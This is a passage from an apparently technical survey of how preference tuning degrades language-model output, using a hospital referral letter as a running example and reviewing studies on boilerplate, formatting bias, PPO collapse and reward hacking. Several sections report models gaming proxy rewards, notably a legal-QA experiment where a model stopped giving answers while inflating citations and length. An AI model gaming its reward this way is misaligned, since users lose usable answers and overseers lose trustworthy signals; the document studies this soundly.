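The sympathetic reply about water and short breaks would suit almost anyone with a headache. Boilerplate dominance means that generic text like this crowds out content specific to the case. Researchers mostly study related problems, such as mode collapse, template convergence and verbal tics, and the measurements used for these problems are not interchangeable.

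### Standard wording and filler

Some text should be the same every time. Suppose every letter from the hospital ends with a notice that its contents are confidential and a number to call if it reaches the wrong person. Nobody wants the model to vary that notice. The paragraph that explains the referral is another matter. A useful version for the patient with the cough might read:

> Mr Hale, 61, has had a dry cough for eleven weeks. His CT scan shows a two-centimetre nodule in the left lung, which was not there in 2023. He smoked for 30 years. Please see him urgently to investigate possible lung cancer.

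A boilerplate version might read:

> Thank you for seeing this pleasant gentleman, who has been troubled by respiratory symptoms for some time. Appropriate investigations have been carried out. We would greatly value your expert opinion on his further management.

Every sentence of the second version is true, but the hospital could send the same text about a man with asthma or pneumonia. A quick test for generic text is whether it would fit in another patient's letter. The confidentiality notice would also fit, so the reader also has to check whether the passage takes the place of a fact about this patient. "Thank you for seeing this pleasant gentleman" would be harmless before the useful paragraph.

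Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, draw a similar line. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has only a weak connection to what the situation requires. Frequency alone doesn't identify one, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance can suit a personal disclosure. For a stock opening, they ask whether it helps the reader or turns up whatever the length and content of the task. (The section on measurement takes up how to count such cases.)

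### How a small advantage grows

Suppose the SFT model writes a boilerplate letter 10% of the time and a specific letter 90% of the time, and the reward model gives boilerplate letters 0.4 points more. By the formula for the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of a boilerplate letter by $\exp(0.4/\beta)$:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times e^{0.4/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of boilerplate letters |
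|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 10% |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 86% |

A lead of 0.4 points is slight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that graders choose the boilerplate letter over the specific one in about 60% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, this mild preference is enough to make an occasional fault the normal output.

The same graders would prefer the tuned model's letters to the SFT model's about 57% of the time because the tuned model writes more boilerplate. The calculation also applies the same 0.4 points to every patient. A generic letter leaves out little when a patient's notes are unremarkable, but for the man with the nodule it would leave out the reason for the referral.

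### Why generic text might score higher

Graders who cannot check a letter against the notes have an obvious reason to like generic text, since it contains little they could find wrong. A grader who reads "Appropriate investigations have been carried out" has no nodule size or scan date to doubt.

Familiarity may add to the advantage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that graders suffer from typicality bias, a tendency to prefer conventional text whatever its merits. They base the idea on findings from psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer. As a stand-in for typicality, they use the probability that a base model (one with no post-training) gives to an answer. They then write the reward as

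$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that, of two equally useful answers, the more probable one gets the higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain a difference in helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from one large base model (Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters) and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from another (GLM 4.5). Part of $\alpha$ could still reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may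 be both more probable and more helpful.

The effect on tuning follows from the formula for the optimum, with the base model as the starting point. The extra term contributes a factor of $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$, which equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplied by the starting probability, this factor gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, so the best model is

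$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one.

Among equally useful answers, tuning thus raises each answer's starting probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results. Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, this shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

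This matters for boilerplate because a stock paragraph comes out nearly the same each time, while a model can word a specific paragraph in many ways. Suppose the starting model gives 10% to one boilerplate letter and divides the other 90% equally among 90 specific letters, at 1% each. Specific letters are nine times as common as boilerplate, but the boilerplate letter is the most probable single text. Take $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so that $\gamma = 3$. If all the letters were equally useful, the boilerplate letter's share would rise from 10% to 92%. (These values are invented. The estimate of 0.57 depends on HelpSteer's rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token, so it does not carry over directly to another reward model.)

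The bias does not always favour vagueness, because the probability of a sentence depends on the prompt. Once the prompt includes the notes, a sentence that repeats the radiologist's finding may be quite probable. Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of the bias in creative writing, simulated dialogue and questions with many valid answers, where no single set of facts has to appear. When they asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three of the answers opened with the disappearance of a woman named Elara and the cold side of her bed.

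Boilerplate may also be rewarded because it makes answers longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of requests for which a short answer is ideal, in order to measure redundant explanation, hedging and boilerplate. It cites earlier work suggesting that preference tuning and language-model judges both reward longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. If a reward model favours length, boilerplate is an easy way to add it, because a model can put a courteous sentence in any letter without finding another fact in the notes. The audit in the previous section found the opposite bias in several newer reward models, so this cause will not apply everywhere.

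### A template without human graders

The story about Elara shows too little variety among answers to one request. The hospital needs only one good letter per patient, so the model can write the same letter each time it is asked about the same patient. But letters about different patients need to differ as much as the patients do.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives a small example of that second problem. A model trained with GRPO had to ask users about their preferences before helping with a medical reasoning task. The eight users had different profiles, including a doctor who wanted clinical depth and a student who wanted step-by-step examples. The model asked all eight about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, in that order. A version that could phrase its own questions defaulted to generic ones and never identified the criteria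 relevant to the task.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger experiment from enterprise software. A language model reads a description of a business process, such as the handling of an order, and produces a diagram in a standard notation called BPMN. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, first on example diagrams and then with a relative of GRPO that works on whole outputs. The reward was automatic and involved no human preferences. For a valid diagram, it averaged three scores between 0 and 1:

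- conformity to 16 rules of the notation, such as having exactly one start event in each process
- simplicity, on 15 measures of size and complexity
- similarity to a reference diagram of the same process, on seven measures.

An invalid output, such as one that the software could not read, earned −1 in one version of the training and 0 in another. Rombach and colleagues then tested each model on 105 new descriptions. These are the results for Qwen, with quality scores averaged over valid diagrams only:

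| Qwen 2.5 | Valid diagrams | Rules | Simplicity | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 78 of 105 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| With penalty (−1) | 101 of 105 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Without penalty (0) | 104 of 105 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

Without the penalty, the rule scores hardly varied between descriptions, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Rombach and colleagues infer that the model produced the same structure for every process, however complex: a small diagram that meets about 12 of the 16 rules. They call this template convergence. The evidence is indirect, since two different diagrams can break the same number of rules, but such uniform scores would be surprising if the structures varied.

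A diagram can score high on simplicity without fitting the process. Rombach and colleagues argue that simplicity is the easiest of the three qualities to improve because a model can always make a diagram smaller, but must understand the particular description to match the reference. A reward for clear and concise letters offers the same shortcut, because a generic letter can easily be both.

Varied diagrams would have earned more reward than the template. With the three scores weighted equally, the model trained without the penalty averages 0.754 and the one trained with it averages 0.793. Counting invalid diagrams as 0 does not change the order. Optimisation still led Qwen to the template, so a developer could not rule out such an outcome by checking that varied diagrams earn more.

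Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented this by forcing the model to produce valid diagrams for many different descriptions, which requires different structures. Their table makes that explanation doubtful, because the template was valid for 104 descriptions and the varied diagrams for 101. They also report that the penalty made no significant difference to Llama, which they attribute to Llama already producing few invalid outputs after SFT. But in the same table, Llama produced only 36 valid diagrams after SFT, fewer than half of Qwen's 78.

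The penalty didn't protect against this in every case either. When Rombach and colleagues kept the penalty but gave the rules three times the weight of each other score, Llama's score for the rules fell from 0.926 to 0.662, with results clustered tightly around the lower value. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two separately programmed versions of the same equal-weight reward left Llama with scores of 0.926 and 0.869 for the rules. Qwen's drop from 0.888 to 0.750 is more than twice that gap, so the template is probably real, but it is unclear why the penalty helped.

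### Habits in released models

Developers of commercial models rarely publish enough for outsiders to trace a stock phrase to its origin. Wu and colleagues reviewed such habits in current models from eight developers, using official documents, research papers and 28 public discussions or personal reviews, but collected no model outputs of their own. Some users complained of long preambles, forced contrasts and repeated explanations, while others praised recent releases for clearer prose. The controlled studies mostly concern older models.

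The review is cautious about the cause. It cites Juzek and Ward, who in 2024 identified 21 words that had become overrepresented in scientific abstracts. Their model comparisons suggested preference training as a plausible contributor, but their study of human preferences was exploratory and did not settle the mechanism. Wu and colleagues add that user complaints cannot isolate a training mechanism inside a commercial service.

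OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) comes much closer to identifying a cause, though for an odd habit rather than a generic one. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and at first seemed harmless. They became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

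The instruction that defined the personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training the words also became more frequent without the instruction, by nearly the same proportion.

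OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a habit. The reward makes the model use the word more often, developers collect the model's answers, and some of those answers become SFT examples. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words.

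This is good evidence that a reward for style can favour an irrelevant detail, and that the habit can spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the reward, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed. OpenAI also does not say whether the reward was based on human judgements, so the case does not show that graders preferred goblins.

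The spread is the more worrying part for the hospital, because a supplier might reward warmth only in letters to patients and later find warm, empty sentences in referrals to specialists. Overuse of "goblin" is also easier to notice than overuse of a phrase like "we would greatly value your expert opinion", which nobody would be surprised to read in a referral.

The loop also makes it harder to distinguish new failures from persisting ones. When one tuned model's answers become SFT examples for its successor, the successor already produces boilerplate before its own preference tuning begins. Comparing the successor before and after tuning would then classify the boilerplate as a persisting failure, even though an earlier round of reward training helped produce it.

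### Losing content along with the form

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that banning a stock phrase, the obvious remedy, can also remove content. They gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests, ten each for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical detail. Each request carried one of eight small restrictions, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o then compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one for comprehensiveness, meaning how thoroughly it covered the topic.

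| Model | Parameters | Loss of comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not published | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 billion | 34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7 billion | 37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3 Instruct | 30 billion | 37.9% | 99.1% |
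| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 48.1% | 99.7% |

These models are mostly small and all now old, but the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one. The loss appeared in all four kinds of task and did not depend on banning a formatting character. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a ban on commas reduced comprehensiveness by 27.0% for the small Llama and 60.9% for Qwen 2.5, and a ban on "the" reduced it by 22.6% and 42.1%, respectively.

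Restrictions that a company might impose had similar effects. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested instructions to omit the opening pleasantry, follow a corporate tone, hedge for legal reasons and write accessibly, and found losses of 22% to 34%. In the most fragile model, suppressing an opener such as "Certainly!" alone caused a loss of 40%. If the hospital's model behaved this way, telling it to drop the courteous first sentence could make it omit some findings from the letter.

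The restricted answers were much shorter, so the judges might simply have preferred longer answers. To check, the team had GPT-4o list the factual claims in unrestricted answers to eight of the requests and look for each one in the restricted answers. It found only 49.8% of them. When bullet points were banned, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were restricted, also found that coverage, correctness and helpfulness suffered more than readability and concision.

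The claim count probably exaggerates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims, and new claims in the restricted answer are not counted. In the human ratings, which do not have this weakness, the loss of comprehensiveness was 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for the small Llama and 46.9% for Qwen 2.5.

The models could do better than their restricted answers suggest. For ten of the requests, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let each model answer freely and then had it rewrite its answer without commas or without "the". Llama's rewrites kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the restriction applied from the start. Mistral's kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen's 59% instead of 13%. The researchers conclude that the models plan a shorter answer as soon as they read the restriction. They support this by showing that they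 could predict an answer's length from the model's internal state before it had written a word.

The same restrictions had small and inconsistent effects on the base versions of three of the models, with judges preferring the unrestricted answer in 45% to 59% of comparisons. The team attributes the fragility to instruction tuning, which they say ties a model's competence to narrow templates. They use the term to cover both SFT and any preference tuning that follows it, so the comparison with base models does not show which of the two is responsible. The requests also called for general knowledge, whereas the facts for a letter are in the prompt, which may make them easier for a model to retain.

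### How much preference tuning is to blame

Zhang and colleagues measured variety at each training stage of a 70-billion-parameter model built with Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's open recipe. They asked the model at each stage to continue the same poems many times, and scored the differences in meaning among its continuations from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%. SFT therefore removed 24.6 points of variety, and DPO removed another 10, about half of what remained.

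When they instead asked for five continuations with a probability for each, variety stayed at around 30% after every stage. The tuned model could still produce many of the rarer continuations, but seldom did on a plain request.

Losing variety also doesn't always mean losing useful variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that measures of variety should ignore poor answers, since random text is extremely varied but useless. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming problems. Each programming problem described only the input and left the model to decide what the program should do.

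For programs, a simple form of their measure is the number that run without error and compute different things, divided by the total number written. In an invented example, an SFT model writes 100 programs, of which 40 run and 30 of those are distinct, so it scores 0.30. A preference-tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 run and 48 of those are distinct, so it scores 0.48. The tuned model scores higher even though only 60% of its working programs are distinct, compared with 75% for the SFT model.

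Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their programming results. Preference-tuned models produced more useful variety overall because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were less varied. Their code also became more uniform in wording and structure, especially after reinforcement learning. In the stories, which GPT-4.1-mini judged for quality and similarity, preference tuning increased both useful variety and variety of wording.

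The result weakens any general claim that preference tuning makes models repetitive, but it depends on what counts as a good answer. A program passed if it ran and returned something. If a similar test for referral letters checked only readability, a polite letter that omitted the nodule would pass, and a measure built on that test would record an improvement. The study also compared answers only with other answers to the same request, so it does not show whether a model writes the same paragraph for every patient.

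Boilerplate can take hold without any preference tuning in the specialised domain. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used SFT to further train an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to summarise financial reports. One version was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another was also trained on about 500 questions and answers on finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. This further training used no reward or judgement of which answer was better.

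Li and Liu then had the models summarise 240 texts, 80 of them excerpts from real company filings, and looked for quantities that the source did not support. They distinguish three levels by how hard the invention is to detect:

- An overt invention is an amount of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a simple search can find.
- A covert-explicit invention is a figure in a professional style without a currency, such as "growth of 11%", which someone has to check against the source.
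- A covert-implicit invention is a claim about quantity without a number, such as "maintained stable debt levels", which only a reader who understands the text can catch.

The original model invented amounts of money in 5.4% of its summaries. The rate rose to 82.5% after training on financial writing, and to 90.8% when the training also included the questions and calculations. (The abstract gives 98% for the last figure, but the text and table give 90.8%.) Covert-explicit inventions appeared in 34.6% of the first trained model's summaries and 45.8% of the second's, and covert-implicit ones in 3.8% and 13.3%.

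Invented stock figures, including "USD 3.3 billion" and "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million", appeared in up to 37–50% of the trained models' outputs, for unrelated companies. Li and Liu call this template injection. It was worst when the source contained no absolute amounts. In those cases, the trained models added an amount in 90% to 100% of summaries, compared with 0.8% for the original model. These figures put false facts in place of real ones, unlike generic sentences in a referral letter, which at least remain true of the patient.

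The increase might have come simply from the larger training set, so Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts of money in 64.6% of summaries, 26.2 percentage points less than the version with calculations. They conclude that the kind of data matters more than the quantity. But the comparison version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented amounts, so the 26.2-point gap is probably too large. The version with calculations and questions was only about 8 points higher than the version trained on 1,000 examples.

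The jump from 5.4% to 82.5% does not depend on that comparison. If a supplier tuned such a model on graders' preferences, the stock figures would already be in place before tuning began.

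## Broken formats: when tuned output can no longer be used

Format breakdown means that the output no longer has the structure its user or receiving program requires. A referral letter can name the nodule and avoid every stock phrase but still never reach the specialist if the parser in the hospital's software, which splits text into its parts by fixed rules, cannot process it.

Suppose the hospital wants each letter as a record like this:

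```
{
  "patient_number": "40718",
  "reason": "Dry cough for eleven weeks",
  "findings": "2 cm nodule, left lung",
  "medication": "None",
  "urgency": "Urgent"
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common way of passing data between programs. If the model leaves out the closing brace, a strict parser rejects the whole record. If it leaves out the urgency field, the parser accepts the record, but the software cannot assign it to a queue. Either version still looks like a nearly perfect letter to a grader.

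In a reward score, as with the grader, clear prose can make up for a missing brace. A parser rejects the output however clear the prose is, and each additional field is another chance to fail. Suppose the model gets each field right 98% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 98% of the fields are correct in a record of any size, but every field is correct in only 90% of records with five fields and 67% of records with twenty.

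Four failures can make a record unusable:

- Invalid structure: the text breaks the rules of the notation, as with the missing brace.
- A missing answer field: the text is well formed but lacks a value that the program needs.
- Text that never ends: the model finishes the record and keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.
- Unrequested formatting: the model decorates the text, for example by writing `**Urgent**`, with asterisks for bold type, where the software expects `Urgent`.

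### Formatting that graders and reward models prefer

Preference data can directly reward decorative formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that judges preferred with those they rejected. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of the rejected ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. In about 170,000 other comparisons judged by GPT-4, the gap for bold text was wider, at 42.8% against 16.8%. The team concludes that GPT-4 also favours answers with emojis and links, a preference that people do not share.

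These figures don't show whether the judges preferred the formatting or the content, since a better model may also use more lists. For each kind of formatting, the team therefore took answers that contained it and removed it, producing 200 pairs with the same content. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
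| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All five favour bold text, but their preferences for other formatting differ. OffsetBias retrained FsfairX to remove several other biases, which weakened its preference for bold text and strengthened its preference for lists. This controlled test did not involve people, so the evidence about human graders comes from the Arena comparisons. A list can also make an answer easier to read, and a reader is then right to prefer it, but it does not help the hospital's parser.

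Very little data can teach a reward model to prefer bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with either from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on what remained. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had this formatting.

| Share of added pairs | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
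| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. A supplier could easily introduce that many by mixing some general chat comparisons with its medical ones.

The team used reward models of this kind to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already wrote many lists and much bold text. DPO made both more frequent, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. A second experiment started from an SFT model that used less of this formatting. PPO and iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers from the current model and trains on them, increased the formatting more than ordinary DPO did. Training on new answers can repeatedly reinforce whatever the reward model overrates. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds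 increased the formatting further.

These tests used general chat prompts. They do not show how often the habit would survive an explicit request for JSON.

### Blank lines with high scores

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) reports that PPO at first produced outputs that scored highly but contained no usable words.

The team trained two small, old open models to summarise rulings of the Icelandic supreme court: GPT-SW3, with 1.3 billion parameters and training on Nordic languages, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and mostly English training. They first trained the models to continue the text of about 5,000 long rulings, then applied SFT on 2,013 shorter rulings with summaries by lawyers. For the preference pairs, they generated summaries with the SFT model that had the best ROUGE score, which measures how many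 words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The paper does not state who chose the better summary in each pair, so it is unclear whether its "RLHF" drew on human judgements.

The reward model overfitted easily, so the team trained it for only one pass through the pairs. When they ran PPO against it, the language model soon produced sequences of empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. Both the rewards and the KL divergence from the starting model rose. The reward model's training pairs probably included no blank pages.

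The team stabilised the training by rescaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start. This may have helped because, in the formula for the optimum, dividing every reward by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. If the original scores had a standard deviation above 1, the rescaling strengthened the KL penalty and kept the model closer to real sentences. It did not correct the reward model's scoring of blank lines. Learning was slow afterwards, and the computing power required limited RLHF to the smaller model.

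An attorney then ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings, with 1 as the best rank, and scored their language and legal accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Summaries by | Average rank | Icelandic | Legal accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | – | 4.96 | 4.80 | – |
| GPT-SW3, SFT only | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 | 0.283 |
| GPT-SW3, RLHF | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 | 0.269 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 | 0.338 |
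| Llama 2, SFT only | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 | 0.306 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 0.314 |

RLHF did better than DPO here, but it barely differed from SFT alone. The attorney ranked the RLHF summaries slightly higher than the SFT ones but scored them slightly lower on both scales. Two other experts ranked the summaries of five rulings and put the SFT model first. DPO gave GPT-SW3 the best ROUGE score of any model and the worst legal accuracy. A few of the DPO model's summaries earned full marks for accuracy, and no other model's did, but many scored 1 or 2. Harðarson and colleagues suspect overfitting.

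According to the abstract, preference training improves legal accuracy, but only one of the three comparisons in the table, the one for Llama 2, supports this. In that comparison, the DPO version started from one pass of SFT, while the team's standard SFT models had five, so the improvement may not be due entirely to DPO.

The attorney also found faults that the ranking does not show. Some summaries broke off early, and others continued with unnecessary sentences after they were complete. In one, the court both dismissed the case and refused to dismiss it. Many omitted the arguments and statutes that decided the outcome.

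### Faults in the optimiser itself

PPO can produce nonsense for reasons other than a bad reward. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, describe three faults in models of 70 to 410 million parameters, a size meant for phones and other devices. They made their preference pairs automatically by cutting texts off mid-sentence, shuffling sentences or attaching the wrong continuation.

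A bug in some versions of a common training library could stop a model from learning at all. Developers often freeze the model and train only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter. These versions froze the adapter too, without warning, so the model stayed the same even though the software generated answers and calculated losses as usual. A supplier could then ship an SFT model as the product of RLHF, with all its earlier failures. Comparing outputs from before and after training would reveal the fault.

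Rounding causes another fault. PPO computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one by taking the exponential of the difference between their logarithms. The number format bfloat16 saves memory but stores values between −16 and −8 only in steps of 1/16, so it rounds −10.02 and −10.04 to −10 and −10.0625, which triples the difference. The exponential magnifies larger errors. Haque and colleagues report that for models below 200 million parameters, ratios exceeded a million in the first steps of training and crashed the run.

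The remaining fault is collapse into incoherent text, which happens when a few extreme rewards push the model towards outputs the SFT model would almost never produce. The blank lines in the Icelandic study fit this description.

All fifteen combinations of model and dataset finished training with a fresh adapter, higher numerical precision, and limits on rewards and updates. Reward rose significantly in only three of them and fell significantly in one. The team compared training with and without these remedies only on the smallest model. Without them, its reward did not change. When the team unfroze the adapter but left out the other measures and the reference model, training failed in the first batch. This test changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each remedy contributes.

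### The missing answer line

Tuning can also leave fluent text in place and remove the one line that the user needs. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced this failure deliberately. They trained Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters on 16 kinds of yes/no question from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. The instructions told the model to finish with exactly "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was a formula that ignored both the answer and whether it was right:

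$$r_{\text{proxy}}(y) = 1.0\,\tilde c(y) + 0.7\,\tilde l(y) + 0.3\,\tilde w(y)$$

Here $c$ is the number of citations, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. The tilde marks a standardised value, which is the raw value minus the original model's average, divided by that model's standard deviation and capped at 3 in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk applied GRPO with a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) for 476 steps and tested the model on 320 new questions.

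| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The loss of the answer line accounts for the whole fall in accuracy. The rise from 55.6% to 65.7% is based on 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model still reasoned as well as before. On a smaller test of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five.

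The length term had the smallest weight in the reward but probably did the most damage. The model could write at most 256 tokens per response, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens at the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The instructions had put the answer at the end of the response, which is the part a token limit cuts off. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. A rerun with a higher limit would separate the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

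They also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under such a reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long and citation-rich text with or without the answer line. If so, a response that ends in "Answer: Yes" gets the same reward as one that does not. Never answering therefore only ties with always answering at full length, though it beats strategies that sometimes give a short answer. The proof explains why the reward didn't protect the answer line, and the token limit may explain why the line disappeared.

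The paper proposes four diagnostics for this kind of failure. The Confidence Theater Score (CTS) is meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks:

$$\mathrm{CTS}(y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.40\,(c-\mu_c) + 0.35\,(l-\mu_l) + 0.25\,(w-\mu_w/10)}{s}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the original model's averages, and $s$ is a scale of about 10.8. One more citation adds 0.037 to the value inside $\sigma$, and one more word adds 0.023. At those rates 86 extra words far outweigh half a citation, so the score in effect measures length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, a level at which nearly all responses looked alike.

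The Citation Plausibility Rate (CPR) checks whether citations have a credible form:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

For response $i$, $n_i$ is the number of citations found and $p_i$ is the number that pass. A response without citations counts as 0. A full citation passes if it names a known series of law reports and has a possible volume, page and year. A bare case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters. All 12 case names found after training passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. The average was only 0.107 because most responses cited nothing, and neither figure measures whether the cases exist.

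The other two diagnostics compare the proxy with a "true" reward, which is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The Goodhart Divergence Metric (GDM) is their correlation over the last $W = 128$ entries in the training log:

$$\mathrm{GDM}_t = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{\text{proxy}},\, r_{\text{true}}\big)_{t-W,\dots,t}$$

The Regret Gap (RG) measures how far the proxy has risen without a matching rise in the true reward:

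$$\mathrm{RG}_t = \big[\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar r_t(t) - \bar r_t(0)\big]$$

The terms $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are smoothed averages of the proxy and the true reward. The factor $\alpha$ converts one scale into the other. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards still move together at that stage. But accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45, within that first tenth. At the end of training, GDM was −0.02 and RG was 1.10, so the proxy had risen without the true reward.

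Both measures correctly indicate a problem, but the true reward they rely on barely reflects this one. The test results imply 160 correct and 128 wrong answers before training, for an average true reward of 0.10, and 23 correct and 12 wrong afterwards, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07 because a missing answer counts as 0. Counting the responses with an answer line would have shown the failure much more clearly.

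This training used no human judgements of responses and no learned reward model, so the experiment does not show that graders prefer citations to answers. A grader would probably object to an unanswered legal question, and a reward model could learn from that. In RLHF, optimisation under a token limit can still push out a required line if the learned reward favours length and gives no credit for that line. The experiment also used only one model, one training run and one set of weights.

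### Text that does not stop

A language model ends an answer by producing an end marker, which it predicts like any other token. If tuning makes the marker less probable, the model keeps writing after the answer is complete. Suppose it stops at the end of each sentence with probability $p$ once the answer is complete. It then writes $(1-p)/p$ extra sentences on average, or about 0.1 at $p = 0.9$, one at $p = 0.5$ and four at $p = 0.2$.

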